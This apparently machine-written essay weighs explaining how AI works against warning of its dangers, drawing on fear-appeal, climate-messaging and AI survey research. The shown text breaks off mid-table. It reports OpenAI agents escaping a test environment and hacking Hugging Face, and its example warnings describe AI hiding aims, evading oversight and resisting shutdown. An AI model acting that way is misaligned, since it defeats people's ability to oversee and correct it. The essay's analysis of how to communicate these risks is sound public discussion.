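# Explaining how AI works and fails, or warning of its dangers: which serves the public better

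## The two strategies and what "better" could mean

Researchers, company heads, campaigners and journalists who speak to the public about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what people most need to hear. Some explain how AI systems work and where they fail, so that people can judge the technology for themselves. Others warn of the dangers AI could pose, including human extinction, so that people will demand action in time. The disagreement became a public quarrel in 2023, when some of the best-known scientists in the field signed a warning about extinction, and it grew much louder in the autumn of 2026.

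Which strategy serves the public better depends on what the public is meant to get from it. A campaigner who wants voters to call their senator has a different goal from a teacher who wants pupils to catch a chatbot's mistakes, but the two often argue as if they had the same goal.

### Three kinds of message

In an explanation, the speaker tells people how engineers build AI systems, what the systems do and where they go wrong. In a warning, the speaker stresses how much harm AI could do, with little or no account of how the harm would come about. In an explained warning, the speaker argues that a danger is real by describing the mechanism that would produce it. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) also emphasizes mechanism, treating explanation as showing how a cause leads to its effect, whereas an assertion only links the two.

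One case can serve for all three. It comes from Random Lengths News' *The Danger Isn’t That AI Is Too Smart—It’s That It’s Stupid* (2026), an opinion piece in a local American newspaper. A con artist told women that he played football for the San Francisco 49ers. Victims looked him up with a search engine, and its AI confirmed the story because, by the columnist's account, the man had spread the false claim all over the internet. An explanation of the case might run like this:

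> A language model wrote this answer. Its makers trained it on a lot of text to predict which words are likely to come next, and it builds its answer from what it learned and from the pages a search finds. It does not confirm the answer with the team. If a swindler repeats a lie on enough pages, the lie becomes the most likely answer, and the model states it in the same confident tone as a true one. It is safer to check the team's own list of players before you send money.

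A warning could start from the same event:

> AI is already deceiving people and costing them their savings. The companies that cannot stop this are racing to build machines far cleverer than any of us. If they succeed, the human race could end.

And an explained warning:

> Nobody programmed this system to back up a swindler. Engineers train such systems on examples and reward answers that look right, and the result can differ from what they wanted in ways they cannot see by inspecting it. In a chatbot, that difference costs someone her savings. But companies now let the same kind of system operate computers for hours on its own. A much more capable system with an aim its makers never intended would have reason to hide that aim and resist attempts to switch it off, and people might find out too late.

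A speaker could attach the plain warning to almost any bad news about AI. The explained warning has steps that a reader can dispute one at a time. She might object, for instance, that the swindle is weak evidence for the rest, since the search engine was repeating planted text and had no hidden aim. Reading the explanation as well would help her make that objection.

Some journalists explain the dangers they warn about. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what AI would have to get much better at before it could threaten humanity: planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. It also tells readers that today's systems have not reached that level.

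In this dispute, existential risk means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. People usually contrast it with present harms, which AI already causes or which critics say it causes, such as biased decisions, false information, lost jobs and harm to children. Framing means choosing which aspect of an issue to put first, which can change how people judge it. For example, a writer could present the football swindle as a matter for the police, a faulty product or an early sign of machines beyond control, without changing any facts.

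### The quarrel since 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award in computer science, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign.

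The 22-word statement warned of extinction from AI without explaining how AI would cause it. The organisers kept it short on purpose. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reproduces their preamble, in which they wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might "open up discussion". The announcement on the forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expresses the hope that the statement would move the subject into the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can raise in public and still expect a hearing. In Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, gives the plainer reason that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

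Critics answered that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that are already here. Within about a week, the education company DeepLearning.AI had published a letter, *Existential Risk?*, calling for "a real conversation about the realistic risks". Hendrycks had tried to head off this objection in the press release, where he named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks and asked governments to confront extinction "also". The objection was about how audiences and politicians use their limited attention, not whether the signatories denied present harms, so supporting it requires evidence about audiences.

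The louder round of warnings began in early September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a post on X accusing the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that the post drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic research team working to keep AI systems to their makers' intended aims, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the public already had a concrete event to connect with the warning. AI agents at OpenAI, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had recently escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

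The science writer Philip Ball was among the first to object at length. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, grants that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere but complains that nobody pressed them. When CNN asked Coxon for the scenario that would end in extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face hack, and Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether that was all he had. Ball is in effect asking that a warning explain how the harm would happen. He then passes on a rival account of the hack from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in which OpenAI's staff had turned off the usual safeguards, had left a route to the internet open by mistake, and could have shut the system down at any time had they been watching. Her account leads a reader to blame the staff rather than the AI, which much of the press had described as having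 "gone rogue".

The exchange was still going on at the end of November. Pinker (2026) announced in the subtitle of *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that he would separate "AI safety" from "AI doom".

### Who argues for what

The computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris sorts public talk about AI into four narratives: hype, doom, denial and normalcy. In *VET*, Morris (2026) worries that exaggerated positions threaten AI literacy, which is people's knowledge of how AI systems work and their skill in using and judging them. Her scheme helps correct the simpler picture of explainers against doomsayers, because many people who reject talk of doom do not propose explanation instead.

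The FrameWorks Institute has a detailed proposal for explaining AI to the public. Its researchers found that Americans tend to picture AI as something objective that runs without people and is opposed to them. People who think this way blame any harm on individual "bad actors" and see little need to regulate an industry. The institute therefore advises speakers to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, to add that it has no awareness, to describe the people who choose the data and test the results, and to show how a society's prejudices get into the data. In the institute's own tests, this kind of message also calmed fears of an AI takeover. Its researchers count that as a benefit because they regard the existential threat as a misconception, but anyone who thinks the threat is real will count it as a drawback.

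FrameWorks also treats explanation as a means to an end, which is public support for rules that protect disadvantaged communities. Some of its model messages warn about present harms and explain how they arise. One is about policing. Police have long patrolled some Black neighbourhoods more heavily and so have made more arrests there. A system trained on arrest records then predicts more crime in those neighbourhoods, and police chiefs send still more patrols.

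Among the critics of doom, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to FrameWorks. They describe AI as a "normal" technology in the sense that electricity is one. They insist that this does not understate its impact, and they fault utopians and pessimists alike for treating AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say that they want to offer "grounded analysis of a topic that tends to attract speculation". They aim to explain AI, but they also forecast that it will spread at the pace of earlier technologies and argue that people can and should keep it under control as a tool. Mitchell also objects to how AI is described. In a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), she says that words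 such as "thinking" and "understanding" suggest a likeness to human minds that the underlying computation does not have.

Other critics aim to challenge the AI industry. The linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna wrote *The AI Con* to fight the industry's hype. Bender told KQED that the technology "doesn't do what it's being sold to do", and Bender (2026) traces the name "artificial intelligence" to a funding proposal for a 1956 summer workshop, where, she argues, it already served as marketing. Readers learn something about AI from this, but the purpose is to get them to resist a product. Gary Marcus, a prominent commentator on AI, calls the extinction scenarios absurd and says that AI "is already causing harms", in a post quoted by Science and Culture Today. He welcomes a senator's letter demanding answers from OpenAI and a lawsuit for more openness from the government, so his remedy is accountability.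 *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, October 2026) argues that the industry itself has imposed the story of all-powerful AI, and that the proper reply is to challenge that framing rather than debate the probabilities. Some critics, including Serazio (2026) in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, add that warnings of extinction also help to sell AI.

Explaining how AI works does not guarantee a balanced view of it. A commentator in China Daily (2026) explains that a chatbot produces the words most likely to follow a prompt, given its training data, and concludes that its responses are "predictable and not inherently dangerous". The explanation is a fair first sketch, but the conclusion does not follow from it. A system can do exactly what its training has made it do and still hurt someone, as the football swindle shows.

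Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute favour warning, and think the public should hear the full danger without softening. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a plain warning, but the subtitle, which Ethics Unwrapped gives as *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, promises an explanation. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), which criticizes the book, divides its argument into three steps: AI improves itself in a rapid "intelligence explosion", this produces a mind far beyond any human one, and that mind has aims fatal to people. The third step rests on Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that AI systems are "grown, not crafted", meaning that training shapes their behaviour and no one writes it out by hand. Most people will see only the title and get a warning without the reasons, while those who read the book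 will get both.

The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* now gives volunteers advice that fits awkwardly with the Center's own famous one-sentence statement on AI risk. It tells them to begin with shared values, avoid jargon and hyperbole, and listen before speaking. It recommends pointing to real incidents, such as deepfake frauds that have fooled executives, before discussing what more capable systems might do. It also asks them to leave people with some hope and something to do, such as writing to an elected representative. The two-sentence core argument it supplies is that experts expect AI far smarter than humans soon, and that there is a good chance nobody will be able to control it. But this argument leaves out why control would fail, so a volunteer who follows the advice exactly will give a friendlier warning without explaining the danger.

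The Seismic Foundation, which works on public engagement with AI risk, favours a third strategy of talking about concrete present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) offer three reasons why talk of extinction fails to rouse people. Reminders of death make people defensive, people underestimate exponential growth, and an AI takeover resembles nothing in their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred these reasons from research in other fields. In their own message test, jobs and children ranked highest and existential risk lowest. This result is consistent with their view that talk of extinction fails to rouse people, but it does not show that these three reasons explain why.

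The foundation's authors accept that AI could cause a catastrophe, while Ball thinks the extinction scenario is a fantasy. Yet both want speakers to put present harms first. The quarrel is therefore partly about facts about AI and partly about tactics, and evidence on one cannot settle the other. For example, a study finding that talk of extinction moves nobody would not help Ball show that extinction is unlikely.

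### Five goals

At least five things could count as success for a message about AI:

1. Correct understanding. People come away with more true beliefs about how AI systems work and fewer false ones.
2. Calibrated trust in daily use. They trust a system where it is reliable and doubt it where it is not.
3. Concern in proportion to the risk. They worry about each danger as much as its likelihood and severity warrant.
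4. Support for policy. They favour particular laws or limits when a pollster asks.
5. Political action. They sign petitions, write to representatives, or change their vote.

The explanation of the football swindle teaches something true and ends with a useful habit, so it ought to help readers understand AI and judge when to trust it day to day. It gives nobody a reason to support a law, though. The plain warning might, but it doesn't make the reader better at spotting the next false answer, and could make her worse. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) claims that overstating what AI can do makes people who are new to it more likely to accept its output when the output is wrong. The article offers no experiment to support this, but the reasoning is easy to follow, since someone who has just heard that AI will soon outwit the human race has some reason to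 believe what it says about a football player. A frightened reader may instead make the opposite error and trust AI too little, refusing to use it even where it is reliable.

Even when judged by a single goal, a message can both help and harm. The FrameWorks Institute admits that telling people AI has no human awareness, though meant to correct one false belief, may strengthen the false belief that a machine working from data must be objective and free of error. Its researchers advise speakers never to use this message without also explaining how data can contain bias.

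Proportionate concern is the hardest goal to measure, because doing so requires knowing the size of the risk. Hubinger's figure was more than 10% within a decade. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites two older estimates. Nine forecasters in 2023 put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%, while a panel of 89 experts and people with strong forecasting records put the chance of extinction by the end of this century at 0.38%. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, interviewed for the article, concludes from the spread that the forecasters are guessing. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise call such probabilities too unreliable to inform policy. If they are right, no one can show whether the public's level of concern is proportionate to the risk. Researchers can still test whether a message shifts concern from one danger to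 another, or raises fear of a harm that is demonstrably rare.

Large majorities can also favour regulating AI without taking political action. Trippenbach and colleagues describe roughly this situation in 2025, when the public broadly backed strong rules but AI had low salience, meaning that people ranked it below most other problems they cared about. They want to raise its salience with stories such as that of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. They acknowledge that a vivid case leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be, but they recommend using vivid cases regardless of how common the harm is. A campaign designed this way could do very well at prompting political action and badly at keeping public concern proportionate.

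Another measure is which policies people end up supporting. Anger over a chatbot's part in a suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which Trippenbach and colleagues hope would later help against catastrophic risks too. They concede that it could just as well lead only to age limits for chatbots.

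## What research on health and climate messages predicts

Psychologists have tested frightening messages since the early 1950s, mostly on subjects such as smoking, dental care, dangerous driving and disease. Climate researchers have tested both frightening messages and explanations of how the planet warms. Experiments on messages about AI are newer and fewer, so people debating how to talk about AI often borrow from this older work. Some of what they borrow is solid, but some rests on findings that other laboratories could not repeat.

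### The theory of fear appeals

A fear appeal tries to change what people think or do by describing a threat, usually a harm that will come to them unless they take a particular step, such as getting vaccinated. Early research gave reason for caution about these appeals. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists three defensive reactions that Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified in 1953: some people stopped paying attention to the alarming message, some became hostile toward the speaker, and some put the message out of mind or played down the threat.

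The communication researcher Kim Witte built such reactions into her extended parallel process model, set out in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992). Listeners first judge how bad the threat would be (severity) and whether it could happen to them (susceptibility). If either looks low, they ignore the message. If both look high, they become afraid, and the fear drives them to consider whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). If they believe both, they act to reduce the danger. If they doubt either, the danger looks unavoidable and they try to reduce their fear instead, by changing the subject, deciding that the threat is exaggerated or resenting the person who raised it.

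In *Public Sensemaking of Risk and Threat*, a Washington State University training video for people who talk to farmers about AI, Kirkpatrick calls fear without efficacy "pretty useless" and applies the model to job loss. A worker who hears that automation may replace her considers whether losing her job would be serious and whether hers is at risk. If she decides that both are true, she asks whether a course in AI literacy would protect her and whether she could learn from it. If she has no faith in the course or in herself, she is likely to freeze or deny the threat.

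### Whether fear appeals work

On average, frightening messages modestly shift people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour toward what the messages recommend. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one, a neutral one or none. The average effect was d = 0.29, meaning that people who received the frightening message scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on these measures than the comparison group. If scores follow a bell curve, about 61% of them would score above the comparison group's average, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

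Messages that told people the action would work, or that they could manage it, had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages that did neither. This supports Witte's view that such assurances of efficacy matter, but it counts against the stronger claim that frightening messages without them will backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for conditions under which fear appeals did harm on average and found none. Fear appeals have still backfired in individual experiments. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes one in which Nyhan and colleagues showed people pictures of sick children to convey the risks of not vaccinating. The pictures increased belief in the false link between vaccines and autism.

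A later meta-analysis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), separated the two kinds of efficacy. It covered 158 comparisons and counted intentions and behaviour but not attitudes. Messages that said the action works had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that gave no such information. Telling people they were capable of the action made no detectable difference (0.29 with it, 0.31 without). The second result is less certain than it looks, because only one study had varied the two kinds of information independently.

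A more frightening message is not clearly more effective. Tannenbaum and colleagues found almost no difference in effect between very frightening and moderately frightening messages in the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, although the estimate was imprecise. An audience that already worries about AI may be no more willing to act if a speaker moves from lost jobs to human extinction.

The evidence is weakest on behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that a frightening flipchart about tetanus led to no more vaccinations than one without the frightening material. An earlier and much smaller meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, which Bigsby and Albarracín discuss, found no significant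 overall effect on behaviour across eight comparisons, although frightening messages had more effect when efficacy was high. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, Kok and others still maintain that fear appeals work only in very rare cases. Researchers disagree about whether a frightening message without efficacy is weak or useless, but in either case a speaker who wants people to act should offer them something effective they can do.

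### An extinction warning that gives the reader nothing to do

The one-sentence statement of 2023 is a good test of the model. Extinction is as severe as a threat can be. Susceptibility is less certain, because the statement gives the reader no reason to think that extinction could happen in her lifetime, and she may give it no more thought. If she believes the signatories and becomes afraid, she will look for something to do, but the statement only sets a priority for governments. According to Witte, she will then deal with her fear instead of the danger, perhaps by joking about it, concluding that nothing can be done, or deciding that the companies are exaggerating to sell their products.

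That last reaction shows a limit of the model. A reader who dismisses an extinction warning as marketing may be protecting herself from fear, or she may have weighed the evidence and be right. Her response looks the same in both cases, so a campaigner who treats every sceptic as in denial assumes the warning is true.

The meta-analyses point to a weak effect and no backfire, which is a milder forecast than the theory gives. But even the figure of 0.21 is probably too high for a bare extinction warning, because it comes from messages that recommended something, such as a vaccination or a medical check, and only left out that it would help. The researchers measured success by how far people moved towards the recommendation. When a message recommends nothing, it is hard to say what would count as success, beyond making people more worried.

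Campaigners can add an action to their warnings, such as writing to an elected representative. Almost anyone can write a letter, so it is easy to give people self-efficacy, the belief that they can take the action. It is much harder to give them response efficacy, the belief that the action will work, and this is the kind that seemed to matter in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis. A tetanus vaccine protects the person who gets it, but a letter about AI protects nobody unless many other people write, legislators act on the letters, and the resulting law restrains companies that may be in other countries. Researchers can show in a trial that a vaccine prevents a disease, but nobody can show in the same way that a given law would prevent extinction. Campaigners can point to occasions when letters changed a vote, but they cannot honestly promise that the vote will be enough.

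Most of the experiments concern private health decisions, so their averages may overstate how well frightening messages work for a shared problem like AI. The closest category in both meta-analyses is environmental and social issues. In that category, Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of only 0.06 on intentions and behaviour, from 11 comparisons. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted attitudes, found 0.24 from 13 samples. The two analyses drew on different sets of studies, so the gap proves little, but it is consistent with the idea that frightening messages about shared problems change opinions more easily than actions.

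Speakers can also use Witte's model to calm people. Kirkpatrick advises anyone who meets a farmer worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to acknowledge the worry and then explain that such a system is hypothetical and unlikely to arrive in the farmer's lifetime. The farmer will then see his susceptibility as zero, and the conversation can move on to privacy. This may well work, but the farmer's concern will be proportionate only if the forecast is right, and people like Evan Hubinger and Philip Ball disagree about whether it is.

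### Three reasons to expect extinction messages to fail

Trippenbach and colleagues go further than Witte's model. They argue that extinction is a bad subject for a public message, whatever action the message recommends, because of how people react to death, exponential growth and things outside their own experience.

Trippenbach and colleagues expect most people to notice a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and then reject it. They base this on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death cause deep anxiety, and that people protect themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. People may therefore dismiss or avoid whatever reminded them of death.

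A classic experiment supporting the theory has proved hard to reproduce. American students wrote about either their own death or something harmless, then rated two essay writers, one who praised the United States and one who criticised it. Those who had written about death favoured the patriotic writer more strongly. *Many Labs 4* (Klein et al., 2022) repeated the experiment at more than a dozen laboratories and could not reproduce the effect, with or without advice from the psychologists behind the original study. Defenders of the theory objected that many of the laboratories had recruited too few people, and that the effect appeared in some of the data under stricter inclusion rules. In any case, the experiment measured loyalty to one's country, which is quite different from ignoring a warning about AI.

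Tannenbaum and colleagues' data provide more direct evidence, because 89 of their 248 samples received a message that mentioned death. The researchers tested three predictions from terror management theory and found support for none. When outcomes were measured on the same day, messages that mentioned death did have a smaller average effect than those that did not (0.16 against 0.34), as Trippenbach and colleagues would expect. But the margins of error overlap slightly, and even the smaller effect is in the intended direction. In studies that measured outcomes more than two weeks later, messages that mentioned death had an effect of 0.35. So mentioning death may weaken a message's effect at first, but there is little sign that it makes most people reject the message.

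Trippenbach and colleagues also mention evidence against their argument. They say *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, mobilised the public even though it was about mass death. They explain in a footnote that people in 1983 knew the pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If that is why the film worked, the obstacle for AI warnings is that the danger is unfamiliar, not that the warnings are about death.

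Trippenbach and colleagues base their argument about growth on people's well-documented tendency to underestimate how fast a quantity rises when it keeps doubling. Something that doubles every month becomes about four thousand times larger in a year, and most people's guesses fall far short of that. They cite experiments going back to the 1970s, including recent work in which educated people made the mistake even when they knew about it. They infer that scenarios such as *AI 2027*, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement, will feel unrealistic to the public.

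None of the studies they cite for this tested reactions to an AI scenario, so this last step is a guess. It also assumes that AI will improve as the scenario describes. Better arithmetic would not change the mind of a reader who doubts that AI systems can keep speeding up their own development. The argument does not apply to dangers that don't depend on runaway growth, such as someone using AI to help make a weapon.

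The argument about personal experience holds up best, but research on fear appeals supports it better than the self-reference effect, which Trippenbach and colleagues rely on. That effect shows that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves, not that they act on it more. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages stressing only the severity of a threat had no clear effect on behaviour, while those that also stressed the listener's own risk did. A speaker can stress personal risk and still discuss extinction, but the finding suggests that she should begin with AI systems her listeners already use or incidents they have heard of, then show how the larger danger could grow out of them.

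### Whether facts change minds

The case for explanation also has a weak point, which critics call the deficit model. This is the assumption that people reject what scientists say, or fear a technology, because they lack the facts, and that giving them the facts will change their minds.

The best-known evidence against the idea that ignorance explains disagreement about climate change comes from the legal scholar Dan Kahan. In *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks* (2012), Kahan and colleagues tested American adults on basic science and skill with numbers, and asked how serious a risk climate change was. The people with the highest scores disagreed with each other most, when they should have agreed most if ignorance were the cause. Higher scores went with slightly more concern among people with egalitarian and communal values, and with less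 concern among those who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom. Kahan thinks that people use their reasoning skills to defend their own group's position.

Even information that nobody disputes can fail to change behaviour. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* compared many ways of encouraging people to act and found that telling them the size of their carbon footprint did not motivate them to change their behaviour, although environmental agencies widely promote carbon footprint calculators.

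But Kahan only surveyed people and explained nothing to them. His questions covered general science, and a person can do well on those without knowing how carbon dioxide warms the planet. Michael Ranney and Dav Clark tested that specific knowledge in *Climate Change Conceptual Change* (2016) and found that hardly any of the Americans they questioned could explain the greenhouse effect. They then gave people, mostly university students, an explanation a few hundred words long. They explained that sunlight arrives largely as visible light, which passes through the atmosphere and warms the ground. The ground gives the energy off again as infrared light, which greenhouse gases absorb. The energy then takes longer to escape into space, so adding more of these gases warms the planet.

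People who read an explanation of how global warming works understood the mechanism better and were also more inclined to accept that humans are warming the planet. Conservatives moved in the same direction as liberals, which suggests that facts do not only harden existing loyalties. The explanation may have been persuasive because readers could check each step themselves instead of having to trust the person making the claim. The experiments do not show that the text made anyone support a carbon tax or use less energy, and the students who took part may be easier to teach than the general public.

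People who want to explain AI often find this result useful, but it applies better to warnings that explain the danger. Ranney and Clark's text described how a danger comes about, and readers became more convinced of the danger. The closest equivalent for AI would be a short account of how training could produce a system with aims its makers never intended. A lesson on why chatbots state false things with confidence has a different purpose, and the greenhouse experiments are weaker evidence of what it would achieve.

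Another way to use explanation is to ask people to explain something themselves. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had people rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. After writing out step by step how the devices worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

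In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked people to explain exactly how a policy, such as a cap-and-trade scheme for carbon emissions, would produce its effects. Afterwards, people were less sure they understood the policy, and their views on it were more moderate. Listing reasons for their opinion did not have this effect. The finding suggested that people with extreme views on AI might soften them if asked to explain how the paradise or catastrophe they predict would come about.

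Earlier research found that asking people to explain how policies work made them less confident that they understood the policies and moderated their political views, but only the first effect has held up well. In three preregistered close replications by Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021), participants again became less confident in their understanding, but their views did not become more moderate. A teacher who asks pupils to explain how a chatbot arrives at an answer can therefore reasonably expect to make them less sure that they understand it, which is a useful start for learning to judge its answers. She has no good reason to expect their opinions about regulating AI to change.

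### A gloomy message in 63 countries

Most of the studies so far measured only one or two outcomes each, which makes it easy to call a message a success or a failure too soon. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, measured four. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 interventions or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One intervention was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. Participants then said how much they believed in climate change, whether they supported policies against it and whether they would share a fact about it on social media. Finally, they could complete up to eight pages of a dull number-searching task, and the researchers paid for a tree for each page completed.

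The gloomy message raised people's willingness to share more than anything else tested, by 12.1% over the control group, and it worked even on many people who doubted climate change. It was less effective than the literary passage at promoting tree planting. It also lowered support for climate policy among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate, who are presumably the people a campaigner would most like to win over.

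| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Gain over control | The gloomy message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making climate change feel closer | 2.3% | Not the most effective |
| Support for policy | Writing a letter to a member of a future generation | 2.6% | Lowered support among people with low to moderate belief |
| Willingness to share | The gloomy message | 12.1% | Most effective |
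| Tree planting | None beat the control group | None | Appeared to reduce it |

The tree-planting result calls for some caution because the interventions that reduced planting also took the longest, so participants may have had less time or patience left for the task. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for this, some of the reductions remained, and five other interventions led to more planting than in the control group. More than half of the control group also finished all eight pages, which limited how much any message could increase planting. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that dwelling on the consequences may have made planting a tree seem futile, which would fit Witte's account of fear without efficacy, but they did not test that explanation.

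The sharing result is easier to interpret, and it is directly relevant to AI warnings that spread as widely as Jacob Coxon's post. In the climate study, a gloomy message spread well but did not increase people's effort, and it reduced some people's support for policy. A large audience is therefore good evidence that a warning raises attention, but not that it wins support or leads anyone to act.

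The tournament does not show whether warning works better than explaining, because none of the 11 interventions explained the greenhouse effect. The closest was a message about scientific consensus, which told people that scientists agree but not why.

A linked study also gives a reason to distrust confident forecasts of how messages will affect people, including messages about AI. Behavioural scientists and members of the public tried to predict the results for American participants. The scientists did better than the public on belief and policy support. On tree planting, neither group did better than simple rules, such as assuming that no message would have any effect.

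### What carries over to AI

Efficacy probably matters for AI messages too, since nothing in the theory ties it to health, though the size of its effect may differ. Studies of AI messages probably also need to measure sharing, belief, policy support and effort separately. Kahan's result is harder to apply to AI because climate change had long divided Americans along political lines by 2012, and a person's view of it was a sign of which side she was on. The result is a poor guide unless AI divides people in the same way, in which case teaching them more science may do little to bring them together.

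The greatest difference between climate and AI is how far experts agree on the mechanism. Physicists agree on how greenhouse gases warm the planet and have measured it, so when Ranney and Clark's readers became more convinced, they also became more correct. AI researchers broadly agree on how a language model produces its answers and why it sometimes states falsehoods, so the comparison with climate is fair on those topics. They do not agree on whether training will give more capable systems hidden aims, or whether people could keep such systems under control. A clear account of how AI escapes control might persuade readers as effectively as the greenhouse text did, and so might a clear account of why it will remain a manageable tool, but at least one of them would make its readers more confident of something false.

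A writer could guard against this by marking the steps that experts dispute and giving the main objection to each. That would make the text more honest but might make it less convincing. Ranney and Clark's experiments cannot show how much less convincing, because there was no comparable dispute about the basic mechanism their text explained.

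## Experiments on warnings about AI

Since 2024, three research teams have run large experiments in which people read an alarming message about AI and then answered questions about it. One team used headlines about human extinction, another a politician's statement about lost jobs, and the third a paragraph about the electricity AI uses. None of the teams gave another group an explanation of how AI works, so their results show how the effects of a warning compare with those of no message or a hopeful one, but not with those of an explanation.

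### How to read a survey experiment

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, or none, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be similar beforehand. If their average answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the message is the likely cause.

Two studies had no comparison group, so their results are harder to interpret. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, and Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, asked people whether a few minutes of reading had made them more concerned. In either study, some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

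A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the message had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A team that tests many hypotheses will get some significant results by luck, about three or four out of 69 if the messages had no effect. Careful teams therefore preregister their hypotheses, recording them before they collect data. They also report p-values adjusted upward for the number of tests.

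A message may have had an effect even if the result is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval gives a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If it runs from −0.2 to +0.4 points on a ten-point scale, the message may have had no effect, but it is very unlikely to have lowered the average rating by a whole point.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a hypothesis based on the critics' objection to the 2023 extinction statement. This distraction hypothesis is that people who read about existential risk from AI become less concerned about its present harms. They ran three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, of whom 1,500 lived in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States.

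In each experiment, one group read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with a short opening text. A second group read about AI's present harms and a third about its benefits, while the control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would all have the same tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. The first experiment asked only about capability, meaning whether AI could cause them. Hoes and Gilardi realised that people might answer based on how probable or how bad an outcome was, so the second experiment asked separately about likelihood within ten years and impact if the outcome occurred. The third experiment used all three measures. The table shows how much higher or lower people who read the extinction headlines rated each item than the control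 group did.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
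| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

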